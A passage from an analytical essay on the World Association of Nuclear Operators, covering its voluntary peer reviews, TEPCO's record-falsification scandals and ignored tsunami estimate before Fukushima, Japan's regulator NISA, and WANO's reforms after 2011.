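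WANO's leaders knew that the centre was weak but took a long time to strengthen it. Carle started an internal review of WANO's structure and effectiveness in 1997, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 2002 the head of the London office became managing director, with somewhat more ability to challenge the regions. *WANO Peer Review Milestone ‘A Significant Accomplishment’* (Dalton, 2010) reported that members voted in February 2010 to restructure WANO, but WANO's own chronology dates the London office's enhanced role and status to 2013.

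### Reviews by invitation

WANO added peer reviews after its first programmes, running two pilots in each region in 1992 and 1993, starting with the Paks plant in Hungary. Wahlström and colleagues date the programme's start to 1991, which may be when planning began. The host plants praised the pilots at WANO's general meetings, and other members were gradually persuaded. Pate said that WANO had "finally" established reviews as a programme in about 1995, six years after WANO was founded.

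WANO reviewed a plant only if the operator asked. The rating afterwards was also voluntary, and Pate estimated that only about a quarter of countries asked for it. WANO therefore lacked most of the pressure that INPO gets from its grades. A member could have a bad review without receiving a grade, and an insurer could not have based premiums on ratings that most plants did not have.

Some large operators, such as EDF and the German utilities, also ran internal peer reviews, and WANO gave them credit for these. WANO asked every member to have some externally directed review at least every three years and a full WANO review at least every six.

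Edward McGaffigan, another commissioner, asked how far WANO could go with a member that would not listen. He recalled that INPO had written to the board of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, in about 1998, and thought the letter had achieved what the NRC's watch lists had not. Pate's closest example was Chernobyl's unit 3, which was still running early in his chairmanship. A WANO team found "some really troublesome situations" there. WANO's governing board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the team's report, and the board informed the G7 countries' nuclear safety representatives. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements.

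In the Peach Bottom case, INPO had asked PECo to show its letter to the regulator and the insurer, but in Ukraine, WANO went to an international agency and foreign governments, and Pate did not mention the country's own regulator. The G7 governments had influence because Ukraine wanted their money. Ukraine had already agreed with them in 1995 to close Chernobyl by 2000, and it shut unit 3 in December 2000. WANO's warning may have made the reactor's last years safer, but it wasn't the reason for the closure.

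WANO let members share their reports with national regulators, and Pate thought that many, perhaps most, did. A plant with a strict regulator could therefore face much the same pressure as an American plant. But Pate said, without naming the countries, that some regulators lacked independence or authority.

WANO told outsiders very little. It did not open a general meeting to the media until 1997, according to The Japan Times' *Concerns over safety of nuclear power increasing* (1997). When Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, asked Pate about plans to extend the lives of Russia's oldest reactors, Pate praised his Russian colleagues and said that their pressurised-water reactors were rugged. Meserve replied that he would not ask about the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. Pate had read many of the review reports, but because they were confidential he could give even a friendly regulator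 only general reassurance.

### No world regulator to turn to

At the beginning of the nuclear age, in 1946, the United States proposed a much stronger system, in which an international authority would control all phases of the development and use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) describes what governments set up instead.

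The IAEA's safety standards bind the projects that the agency assists, but each state decides whether to adopt them for its other projects. In 1960 the agency approved rules that allowed it to send safety inspectors to nuclear facilities in some circumstances, but it never inspected one uninvited. In 1976 it changed the word "inspections" to "safety missions", and these have generally gone only where a government has asked for them. The teams have sometimes advised that a reactor should not keep running unless its safety improved, but the government still made the decision.

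The same agency had much stronger powers over weapons material. Under agreements linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that nobody has diverted material to make bombs. Governments accepted these inspections early on because they saw diversion as a threat to other countries, but they mostly regarded power plant safety as a domestic matter.

Chernobyl only partly changed that view. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in October 1996, requires each member country to have a regulator that can license and inspect plants and enforce the rules. The regulator must be separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. If a country cannot make a plant safe enough, it must close the plant "as soon as practically possible". Negotiators softened this part of the treaty because some states said they could not afford to shut reactors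 without compensation.

Countries with few or no nuclear plants had mostly wanted mandatory controls run by the IAEA, but those with large programmes preferred incentives and largely got their way. Under the resulting treaty, each country writes a report on its own programme, and the others question it at a meeting held at least every three years. The review does not include plant visits. GAO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, written while countries were still working out the details, noted that the treaty has no sanctions for non-compliance and relies on peer pressure.

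WANO therefore had only another peer review above it, this time among governments, rather than an enforcer. The Convention could still help indirectly by encouraging countries to build up their own regulators. Most member countries thought it had strengthened safety, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). But a government could leave its regulator weak if it was willing to accept criticism at a meeting every three years.

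### The case for pressure among colleagues

Washington argued that voluntary reviews could still work. She gave the example of science, where researchers who present poor data may lose promotions and grants because their colleagues think less of them. Peer review defines a group of equals, whose members then face peer pressure and public scrutiny if they fall short. It also eases some worries about sovereignty, because a government that would reject an order from abroad may welcome advice from foreign engineers who run similar plants. Washington pointed to the reviews then under way in central and eastern Europe. She expected that as more plants accepted reviews, the others would find it harder to justify refusing, and that countries might eventually agree to stricter obligations.

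WANO met these conditions only in part. Its confidentiality ruled out most public scrutiny, and peers cannot put much pressure on a company if they don't know how its review went. Washington also cited Rees's point that peer expectations are strongest in small groups that meet face to face and stay together for a long time. INPO's closed session for chief executives is fairly close to such a group. WANO held general meetings only about every two years, and the one in Seoul in March 2002 had about 350 delegates from 32 countries.

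She acknowledged that such reviews can fail. Reviewers may sympathise too much with colleagues' difficulties, or go easy on them in the hope of lenient treatment later. One critic of the IAEA's missions thought that states ignored many of the recommendations, perhaps because they wanted approval more than advice. Publishing the names of poor performers might shame them into acting, but it might also lead them to stop asking for reviews. INPO has less reason to worry about this because of its link with the insurer.

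### Better results at the bottom

Pate's main evidence of success was an index that combined several measures of plant performance. For the lowest quartile of reactors, the index rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. Reactors around the world were also available to generate about nine per cent more electricity, which he equated to adding more than 40 reactors.

He attributed much of this to plants comparing themselves with one another. Plants sent their data to WANO, and each could see which quartile it was in. Those in the lower half worked to move up and asked better plants about their methods. WANO only had to manage the database. If he was right, operators cared about their standing even when nobody could punish them for a low one.

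But most of these improvements also made money, because a reactor that breaks down less often sells more electricity. The net cost of such a repair, C in the simple model, is small or even negative, so the operator needs information more than pressure. Leverage matters for changes that cost a lot and bring in no revenue, such as better protection against a flood that may never come, and a plant could do very well on Pate's index without making them.

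It is also hard to know how much of the improvement WANO caused. About a quarter of the world's reactors were American, overseen by INPO and the NRC, and their average load factor rose from about 60 per cent in the early 1980s to 90 per cent by 2003, so they may account for some of the rise in the lowest quartile. Eastern European plants were also getting much more technical help from the West. The index covered 373 reactors in 1990 and 428 in 2001, so the lowest quartile did not contain the same plants throughout. Every country with nuclear plants took part in WANO, so there were no non-members for comparison.

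Meserve, who had just returned from a review meeting of the Convention, also said that other regulators there seemed to suspect that plants could manipulate their performance data. Pate said that WANO compared plants' figures with one another and sometimes checked them during peer reviews. It had found mistakes but none that looked deliberate.

Some operators clearly used WANO well. By 2000, the Darlington plant in Canada had a maintenance backlog, and its staff were making more errors. It began having peer reviews every two years instead of every three and sent staff to join reviews of excellent plants abroad, Nuclear Engineering International reported. They brought back solutions. But Darlington's managers wanted the help, so its recovery is better evidence of WANO's ability to persuade than of its leverage. Pate himself thought that perhaps half the benefit of a review came from the plant's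 own preparation for it.

The improvement later stalled. In August 2011, WANO's managing director reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* that performance had been flat for five years and that the gap between the top and bottom quartiles had not closed (Felgate, 2011). Plants already close to the best achievable results naturally improve more slowly, but that does not explain why the bottom quartile failed to catch up.

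### Late reviews and silent units

WANO beat its first target for peer reviews but missed its second. It aimed to review half the world's plants by 2000 and reviewed 62 per cent. At its 1999 general meeting, it set a goal of reviewing all of them by 2005. Pate was confident in 2002, when 93 per cent of plants had been reviewed or had a review scheduled. But according to World Nuclear News' *Safety milestone for WANO*, WANO did not reach the goal until the end of 2009, four years late.

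Pate's figures imply that around 14 of the world's 200 or so stations had no review planned in 2002. Those stations may not have caused the delay, since new plants also opened in the following years. WANO may also have been short of reviewers. To visit 200 stations every six years, it needed to do about 33 reviews a year. Pate counted 187 reviews by May 2002, and WANO carried out its 200th in June and July 2003. If both counts are on the same basis, WANO was working at less than half the necessary pace.

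WANO's 200th review was at the South Ukraine plant, eight years after the plant's first. A senior manager there said the staff had been quite sure of their fire protection until the reviewers found significant room for improvement. A long gap between reviews can therefore leave a plant with faults that its staff would have been willing to fix.

When WANO announced in February 2010 that it had reviewed every plant, Felgate told Dalton it was a significant achievement that every nuclear unit had "voluntarily signed up". That was fair, since no authority had required them to. But participation was still uneven. According to Felgate's figures from August 2011, 21 stations, roughly one in ten, had missed the six-year target, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. Felgate was also concerned that reviewers kept finding the same problems.

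WANO asked for at least one event report per reactor per year. Reporting had been rising steadily, but about 30 reactors, or some 7 per cent, were silent units, whose operators reported nothing. A large plant is unlikely to have nothing worth reporting year after year. A report takes work and may be embarrassing, while most of the benefit goes to other plants. A silent unit's operator could still learn from everyone else's reports, so it had little selfish reason to send its own.

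Governments had a similar problem with their own reporting system. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries, received only about 200 event reports from participating countries for 2005 to 2008. With some 440 reactors in the world, that is roughly one report per reactor every seven to nine years. This system and WANO's may have had different thresholds for reporting, but government involvement did not by itself produce many reports.

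Felgate's other worrying figure was that 62 per cent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience already on file. This suggests that many plants had access to a relevant warning and did not use it well. The figure does not measure how often WANO's warnings failed, because it leaves out the events that warnings prevented. It may also rise simply because the file grows each year, which makes a new event more likely to resemble an old one.

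Plants with strong regulators ignored warnings too. Attendees at WANO's 2003 general meeting in Berlin heard about a series of serious events at nuclear sites, including falsified data at Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) and corrosion that had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The industry had known for years that plants like Davis-Besse were prone to the cracking that led to the damage. Boron deposits had been visible there since the mid-1990s, but managers explained them away. At Philippsburg in Germany, staff had learned nothing from earlier trouble with the same valve. Davis-Besse had both INPO and the NRC overseeing it, so evidently even that oversight does not guarantee that an operator will learn from others.

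WANO's record suggests that comparison with peers can greatly help operators who take part and want to improve, especially when the improvement pays for itself. It was much less effective with operators who stayed away. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director in 2003, told the Berlin meeting that "if a member is not participating in WANO, we should be concerned," but he could do little more than voice that concern. Expelling a member would have defeated WANO's purpose of reaching every plant, and Pate had defended admitting Iran in 2002 on the ground that WANO wanted to help any civil plant run safely.

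Stations that hosted their reviews late and units that did not report were easy to count. But an operator could host its reviews on time, send in its yearly report and still leave a fault unrepaired when it was expensive to fix. WANO's published figures did not show how often that happened.

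## TEPCO's record before Fukushima

TEPCO, Japan's largest utility, left a fault of this kind uncorrected at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height it had prepared for. TEPCO still had no defence against such a wave on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the plant and three reactor cores melted. The company belonged to WANO and had hosted its reviews. Japan had a national regulator with the power to close the plant, so at first sight the accident doesn't fit the idea that WANO was weak because no government enforcer backed it.

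Before the accident, TEPCO had been through two scandals over falsified records. In the first, several groups made the company take very costly steps, but WANO does not seem to have been one of them.

### Cracks, false records and 17 idle reactors

Between 1986 and 2001, General Electric inspected and repaired parts inside TEPCO's reactors, including the core shroud, a cylinder around the fuel that directs the flow of water. Some of the parts had cracks. TEPCO's engineers did not report all the cracks to the government, and they deleted or falsified some records.

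In *Reconstruction after Misconduct*, a speech he gave as TEPCO's president, Katsumata (2003) blamed this partly on the rules. Japan's technical standards described a reactor as it was when new and made no allowance for harmless wear. An engineer who reported a crack could expect a long shutdown while the government considered how to repair it, so engineers who were confident that a crack was harmless kept quiet. Katsumata had an interest in making his staff's behaviour understandable, but the incentive he described is plausible.

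It also complicates the simple model of when an operator fixes a fault, which treats a strong regulator purely as a reason to fix it. In the invented example, the repair cost 40 and, with a strong backstop, leaving the fault alone cost 90. Suppose that the operator can't make the repair without telling the regulator, and that telling the regulator brings a one-in-four chance of a shutdown costing 400. The repair now has an expected cost of 40 + 0.25 × 400 = 140, so the operator does better to hide the fault. A heavier penalty would make this worse, because it would also raise the cost of reporting. The regulator would have to get better at finding faults itself, or be more lenient with operators that report them.

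A General Electric employee told the trade and industry ministry (later called METI) about the cracks in July 2000. The ministry said nothing publicly until 29 August 2002, when it admitted that it had been working with TEPCO to sort out the faults, Nuclear Engineering International reported. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had acted on a similar tip within about a week. Sleeping operators were plainly dangerous, whereas TEPCO's investigators concluded that the cracks were not. That makes the comparison a little unfair to the ministry, but it does not explain why the ministry kept quiet for two years.

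In May 2002 General Electric warned TEPCO that records at other plants might be wrong too. TEPCO set up a committee, which examined 29 cases and judged 16 of them serious. In September, newspapers reported possible cheating on a leak test of a reactor's containment, which has to hold in radioactive material after an accident. TEPCO asked five outside lawyers to investigate, and they confirmed that workers had injected air into the containment of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 during tests in 1991 and 1992 to lower the measured leak rate.

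The nuclear regulator, NISA, then ordered Unit 1 to stay shut for a year, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). TEPCO shut down its other reactors one by one to check for leaks, and on 15 April 2003 all 17, nearly 30 per cent of its generating capacity, were idle. At an illustrative price of $30 a megawatt-hour, they would have earned about $12 million a day. TEPCO also had some 14,800 people review old inspection records over five months. Its chairman, president and several other senior figures resigned.

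The communities around the plants then held up the restart. Local officials said that even if the reactors were technically safe, they would not let TEPCO run them until they trusted the company again. TEPCO sent people to every household in these communities to apologise. By mid-August, when demand for electricity rises sharply, it had restarted only five reactors. It avoided a power shortage by restarting old thermal plants, buying electricity from other companies and asking customers to use less. Local mayors also cancelled agreements that would have let TEPCO burn fuel containing plutonium.

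*What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* (Kitamura, 2013) says that the municipalities' safety agreements with the utilities lacked a proper legal basis. Local officials had little formal power but a lot of leverage, because the public knew what TEPCO had done and the company needed its neighbours' goodwill for as long as it ran the plants. WANO's findings, by contrast, were secret, and TEPCO could run its plants without WANO's goodwill.

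### A promise to WANO

WANO first reviewed Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant on the other side of Japan, in 1999 (TEPCO, 2012), before the scandal broke. Some of the 29 cases were there. WANO's report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found any false records. It would not be surprising if they missed them, since TEPCO's engineers had hidden the same cracks from the government.

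After the scandal became public, Katsumata gave his speech at WANO's 2003 general meeting in Berlin. He called the misconduct deplorable and described TEPCO's response. The company had set up a panel of outsiders to discuss nuclear safety and an audit department that reported directly to the president. Staff and contractors had already sent in thousands of reports through a new system for reporting defects. He said that TEPCO wanted to become "the world's greatest nuclear operator" and asked for WANO's continued support and guidance.

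Katsumata presumably found it uncomfortable to describe such a scandal to his peers, but by then the government, the press and the host communities had already forced TEPCO to act. WANO may have set conditions in private, but if so, neither side disclosed them at the meeting. The IAEA was in no stronger position, because it needed an invitation before it could help. It offered help in 2002, but no Japanese organisation had invited it by the time of Nuclear Engineering International's report.

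The people who put pressure on TEPCO in 2002 wanted honest records, and the company put its effort into those. Its reforms seem to have made staff more careful about paperwork without making them think harder about accidents. In 2013 TEPCO admitted that its thick new manuals had required much the same treatment for trivial and serious defects. After the reforms, government inspectors came four times a year to check that staff were following the manuals, and staff came to think that satisfying the inspectors was enough. The company also split up the group that oversaw reactor safety when it reorganised its power stations after the scandal.

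It did not fully succeed even at that. In November 2006 TEPCO announced that staff had falsified data on seawater temperatures at two of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactors. It searched the whole company for similar cases, and in April 2007 it published the results and explained why its extensive check of 2002 and 2003 had missed them. Seven of Japan's 12 utilities admitted in 2007 to falsifying safety records, according to *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary by the American think tank Brookings. METI imposed penalties and issued orders, and TEPCO (2008) reported to the ministry on how it was carrying out the orders.

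TEPCO does not credit any of these disclosures to a peer review. They came from a contractor's employee, newspapers and the company's own searches. WANO and the Japanese industry's own review body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), had both sent reviewers. JANTI reviewed Fukushima Daiichi in January 2006 and returned in May 2007, according to TEPCO (2007). It planned to publish the results of its second visit on its website, so it was more open than WANO.

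### The tsunami estimate

TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile had reached nearby in 1960. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis. TEPCO used it to raise the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, then lifted some pumps and made buildings more watertight.

In July 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had assumed that no tsunamis would start off Fukushima because nobody had recorded a large one there. Its staff could easily see that the panel's view would raise their tsunami estimate, but they left the question to a longer study by the civil engineers.

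NISA ran a study group on flooding in the first half of 2006, with TEPCO as an observer. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves higher than the design height would do to Unit 5 and what could protect it. The company did not seriously evaluate the ideas, though it later thought some of them would have been useful. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, a parliamentary investigation found that TEPCO had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off all power at the plant. NISA did not tell the company to prepare for such a flood.

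TEPCO calculated the figure of 15.7 metres in 2008, while rechecking its plants against new earthquake guidelines. Its staff took a model of the earthquake behind the Meiji Sanriku tsunami, which had struck further north, and moved it to the sea off Fukushima, as the government panel's view implied they should. That summer they estimated that a sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen. Managers decided they couldn't verify the tsunami calculation, and in June 2009 they asked the civil engineers to review it. In August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on protective measures, because the person coordinating the issue feared waiting for the review would cause more delay.

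TEPCO had some reason to doubt the calculation, which depended on an earthquake that nobody had seen in that place, and experts disagreed about whether it could happen. But TEPCO's tsunami records for this coast went back only about 400 years. If a huge tsunami has a 1-in-400 chance of happening each year, there is a 37 per cent chance that 400 years will pass without one. TEPCO wrote in 2013 that reactor designers generally ignore only events expected less than once in a million years, and the records could not come close to showing that a huge tsunami was that rare. Managers had asked whether one would come, but had paid too little attention to what would happen to the reactors if it did.

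TEPCO could also have acted before the science was settled. It later said that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power sources might have prevented the worst releases of radioactive material. These measures would have been much cheaper than a sea wall, but staff hadn't considered them properly because they thought flood protection meant keeping the water out altogether.

NISA knew part of this. According to Suzuki (2012), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, TEPCO reported preliminary results to it in June 2009 and briefed it on a possible 10-metre tsunami on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Suzuki was then vice chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, so even this lower estimate should have caused alarm. Nobody penalised TEPCO for the delay before the accident,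 and there is no public evidence that WANO knew of the estimate.

At the end of February 2011, TEPCO told NISA that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA gave the company until June to produce a plan to correct this. The missed inspections were a sign of poor maintenance, but they probably did little to cause the accident, because the flooding would have disabled the equipment even if TEPCO had inspected it.

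### A regulator inside the energy ministry

Japan created NISA in January 2001. IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes NISA as part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply and was itself part of METI. The same minister was therefore responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office checked NISA's licensing work, but its role was mainly advisory.

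In June 2007 the IAEA sent a team of senior regulators from nine countries to review NISA. The team judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer, according to IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). It also praised how NISA investigated major incidents and made operators respond. This was also a peer review, and the team depended heavily on documents and presentations from its hosts. Kitamura, who worked for the industry's new safety institute, gave the IAEA more credit, writing that it had raised the problem of independence and that Japanese politicians did nothing about it.

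The parliament's investigation was much harsher. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. Suzuki quotes the commission as saying that "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases". The commission also found that TEPCO and the regulators could have prevented the accident by acting properly on the information they had.

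The industry had several ways to influence its regulators. Retired officials often took jobs with the companies they had dealt with, and one senior METI official joined TEPCO. When the government set up a panel to revise nuclear safety standards in 2005, 11 of its 19 members came from the industry, according to Brookings. The utilities' federation also strongly opposed legal requirements to prepare for severe accidents. It feared the cost, and it feared that new rules would help campaigners suing to cancel reactor licences argue that existing plants had not been safe enough. The government left the measures voluntary.

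A separate government committee was less critical than the parliament's commission. It accepted that TEPCO and the regulators had not imagined so large a tsunami, but still found their preparations inadequate. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations, found that they mostly agreed that oversight was weak and preparation poor, though TEPCO's report differed on some points. After critics called that report, published in 2012, an exercise in self-justification, the company conceded in 2013 that it might have avoided the accident.

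TEPCO's evident fear of a shutdown is compatible with the finding of capture, because its staff feared the host communities and the courts as well as NISA. NISA had kept a reactor shut for a year, and TEPCO wrote that its staff had worried that admitting new risks would lead to excessive demands and long closures. NISA was unlikely to order a sea wall on its own initiative, but it might have had no choice if the public had learned that a 15-metre wave was possible. TEPCO therefore had a strong reason to keep the estimate private while it continued to study the problem.

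Japan's regulator, NISA, therefore had legal power, but a WANO team that found a costly fault could not have counted on it to press TEPCO about the fault. The common explanation that WANO is weak because it has no backstop looks right here, provided that "no backstop" includes regulators who have the power to act but won't use it.

### What WANO's reviewers looked for

A review body has to be able to find a wide range of faults, and it needs leverage over the operator once it has found one. At Peach Bottom, INPO could find the faults but for a long time lacked the leverage. WANO's reviewers seem to have missed the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi because they weren't looking for it or weren't able to see it.

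TEPCO counted five WANO reviews of its plants before the accident: two at Fukushima Daiichi, one at nearby Fukushima Daini, and two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. WANO had also done one corporate peer review, which looks at an operator's headquarters and top management. The reviews at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in 1999 and 2010, were 11 years apart, well over WANO's six-year target. TEPCO's count gives no dates for the other reviews and WANO's reports are confidential, so it is unclear whether any WANO team visited Fukushima Daiichi after the 2008 calculation.

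Even a well-timed visit might have made no difference. TEPCO wrote that WANO, the IAEA and JANTI had mostly asked for improvements in operations, maintenance and radiation control. In February 2008, weeks before TEPCO began its tsunami calculation, WANO's Tokyo centre held a seminar on the weaknesses that reviewers kept finding at its members' plants. 簡 and 蔡 (2008), two managers from Taiwan's state-owned power company, listed topics including management effectiveness, self-assessment, human performance and fire protection, but not flooding. The industry was discussing natural hazards separately. On the same trip, the two managers attended a conference on earthquakes, which Japanese organisations had arranged after one shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007.

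WANO did not judge whether a plant's basic design was adequate. According to Nuclear Plant Journal, it still did not evaluate plant design or recommend changes to it after widening its reviews in response to Fukushima. A team could check that TEPCO's staff followed their procedures and kept the diesel generators in good order, but its role did not include assessing whether the sea could flood the generators where they were. INPO (2012) wrote that just before the earthquake the Fukushima plants were in good condition, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. A visiting team might easily have reached the same conclusion without learning anything about the tsunami risk.

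There are good reasons for this limit. Twenty reviewers can't recalculate a plant's defences in two weeks, and operators are not necessarily experts on earthquakes. Governments license designs, so a private body that challenged a licence would be opposing the regulator as well as the operator. Design changes also cost much more than better training or procedures, so pushing for them would take more leverage than WANO had.

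WANO could also warn TEPCO by passing on what had happened at other plants. TEPCO heard about several relevant events. At Blayais in France in 1999, a flood got past the protective walls, inundated three buildings and cut off power. The Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all power in 2001, and a tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India in 2004. Fukushima Daiichi had its own warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe disabled an emergency generator. When TEPCO reviewed the foreign cases, it mostly asked whether the same causes could occur at its plants. It decided that they couldn't, or were very unlikely to, and paid little attention to what would happen if power or cooling failed for some other reason.

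One important lesson never reached TEPCO. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. The measures included using fire engines to inject cooling water and portable batteries to restore instruments, both of which TEPCO's staff had to improvise in March 2011. TEPCO said it had not learned about the measures from its WANO reviews, its Washington office or staff who visited American plants, but conceded that its people had overlooked clues in published American reports.

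### Would a stronger WANO have prevented the accident?

Even if WANO had had all of INPO's advantages in 2008, including a regulator willing to act, its reviewers would still have spent their time at Fukushima Daiichi watching operators and maintenance crews. They would have had little reason to ask for an internal tsunami calculation, and TEPCO had good reasons not to volunteer it. More pressure might even have made the company more secretive, just as the fear of long shutdowns had led its engineers to hide cracks.

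A better argument for the claim is that a stronger WANO could have changed how TEPCO's managers approached safety, and they would then have dealt with the tsunami risk themselves. Reviewers could have seen the faults at head office. TEPCO later wrote that its executives had focused mainly on keeping the reactors running and had not treated continuous safety improvement as important. Its staff were almost always preparing for some review or audit, and they tried to avoid findings instead of learning from them. When reviewers found a problem, the department concerned dealt with it neatly and the rest of the company took little notice. WANO could have raised such problems in its corporate review, and with more leverage it might have made TEPCO's directors take them seriously.

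INPO eventually did something like this at PECo, but only with the help of a two-year shutdown. TEPCO also idled its reactors and lost its chairman and president after the 2002 scandal, yet under their successors the company still set the tsunami estimate aside. Replacing leaders is not enough if the new ones keep the same priorities. Kitamura thought the utilities had replaced top managers partly to escape public criticism, without looking for the root cause. A stronger WANO might have insisted on deeper change, but that does not mean it would have prevented the accident.

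Broader WANO reviews might have helped more, even without stronger powers of enforcement. If WANO had reviewed flood protection, its team could have included an engineer from EDF who had seen how flooding affected electrical equipment at the company's Blayais plant. TEPCO might have taken such an engineer's advice to waterproof the battery rooms, since the work was cheap. WANO's secrecy would have let TEPCO discuss the risk without immediately alarming people near the plant, though local officials might still have asked why it was installing watertight doors.

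A sea wall, by contrast, would have cost tens of billions of yen, probably too much for persuasion alone to get it built. The tsunami also came only 32 months after TEPCO's cost estimate in July 2008, so a wall begun after a WANO review in 2009 or 2010 might well have been unfinished.

The Japan Atomic Power Company did respond to outside warnings, building walls to protect its Tokai Daini plant, further south on the same coast. Kitamura credits the walls with saving the plant from a severe accident in 2011, and he doesn't mention any part played by WANO. Tokai Daini had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, so a Japanese operator could take a tsunami warning seriously even under NISA. But the wave at Tokai Daini was much lower, and a fairly modest wall could keep it out. The company's decision shows that some operators will make affordable safety improvements without much outside pressure.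 It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the bill were as large as TEPCO's.

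## What WANO changed after 2011

A month after the tsunami, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said that the nuclear industry had been overconfident. He said WANO had used the lessons of earlier accidents to improve reactor operation but not reactor design. He wanted safety assessments of a design to consider the reactor's surroundings. He also criticised the usual assumption that only one reactor on a site would have an accident at a time, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

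By then WANO had set up a Post-Fukushima Commission to decide what it should change. Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation chaired it, and its 14 members were mostly senior executives of operators. Felgate lists people from Russia's Rosenergoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, EDF and Kansai Electric, but nobody from TEPCO. The commission made five recommendations: widen the scope of WANO's work, plan a worldwide response to accidents, make WANO more credible by changing its peer reviews, make it more visible, and make its services more consistent across regions.

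WANO's governing board approved the recommendations on 23 October 2011. Two days later, members voted for them unanimously at a general meeting in Shenzhen, China. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* put attendance at about 600. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", although it had exposed gaps in what WANO covered. This was fair in a narrow sense, because nobody had asked its reviewers to judge TEPCO's tsunami defences. But an organisation that blames gaps in its coverage will tend to expand that coverage, as much of the reform programme did.

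The unanimous vote shows that members were willing to accept more scrutiny. It may also mean that the package contained little that worried them. A plan to publish bad reviews, or send them to national regulators, would probably have met some opposition.

### Wider and more frequent reviews

WANO turned the recommendations into twelve projects, four of which widened what its reviewers examine. From April 2013, review teams checked whether a plant and its parent company were ready for an emergency. WANO also added two other subjects relevant to the Fukushima Daiichi accident: severe accident management (the people, equipment and instructions needed to limit the damage once an accident has begun) and the cooling of used fuel stored on site.

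The fourth subject, design, was harder. Dalrymple, a journalist who interviewed WANO's new chairman and managing director in 2013, wrote that WANO had yet to settle the project's scope. WANO eventually chose what it calls design-informed reviews, in which a team reads general information about a plant's design and checks that the operator is looking after the features that safety depends on. The team still does not judge the design itself. It might now notice that a watertight door doesn't close, but it would have no mandate to say that the sea wall is ten metres too low. Stricker had seemed to want more than this in April 2011.

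Two more projects dealt with communication during and after an accident. Under an emergency support plan, WANO has promised to coordinate requests for expert help within 72 hours. It also sends chief executives a short factual report when something newsworthy happens at a plant, and had sent 15 by the time of its progress report (WANO, 2015). Both are useful, but neither gives members more reason to fix faults.

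WANO also shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four, with a follow-up visit after two. If a fault appears at a random time, the average wait for the next full review falls from three years to two. Follow-ups weren't new, but WANO now scheduled them for every member, so managers can expect to be asked about repairs they put off.

The world has about 200 stations, so the new schedule requires about 50 full reviews a year. WANO's *2014 Year-End* (2014) reports 46 reviews of operating plants in 2014, which is close to that pace. Ten years earlier, WANO had carried out less than half the reviews that a much easier target required. The pandemic does not seem to have done lasting harm. In *I Don't See Any Other Industry Which Is So Willing To Do* (Dalton, 2022), WANO's chief executive at the time, Ingemar Engkvist, said that the Paris centre had carried out 52 visits in 2021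 and had to reschedule only a couple.

These changes required many more staff. WANO had 170 in 2011 and planned to have nearly 400 by 2014, some permanent and some on two-year loans from members. The World Nuclear Association described this as an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 people per reactor, and noted that WANO's fees would still be only about 5 per cent of what a typical utility pays for insurance. Members had become willing to pay for more reviews. But reviews are cheap compared with the changes that reviewers may recommend, so the larger budget is little evidence that members would also pay for those changes.

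Another project, peer review equivalency, was meant to reduce duplication by letting members count another body's review towards the four-year obligation if it meets WANO's standard. Candidates include reviews by INPO, the IAEA and JANSI, the Japanese industry's new review body. Nuclear Plant Journal reported in 2018 that WANO had a stringent process for testing these reviews, but WANO's *Peer review* still describes WANO as working out which ones qualify. The test needs to be strict because otherwise an operator could replace a WANO review with a more lenient one by reviewers from its own country.

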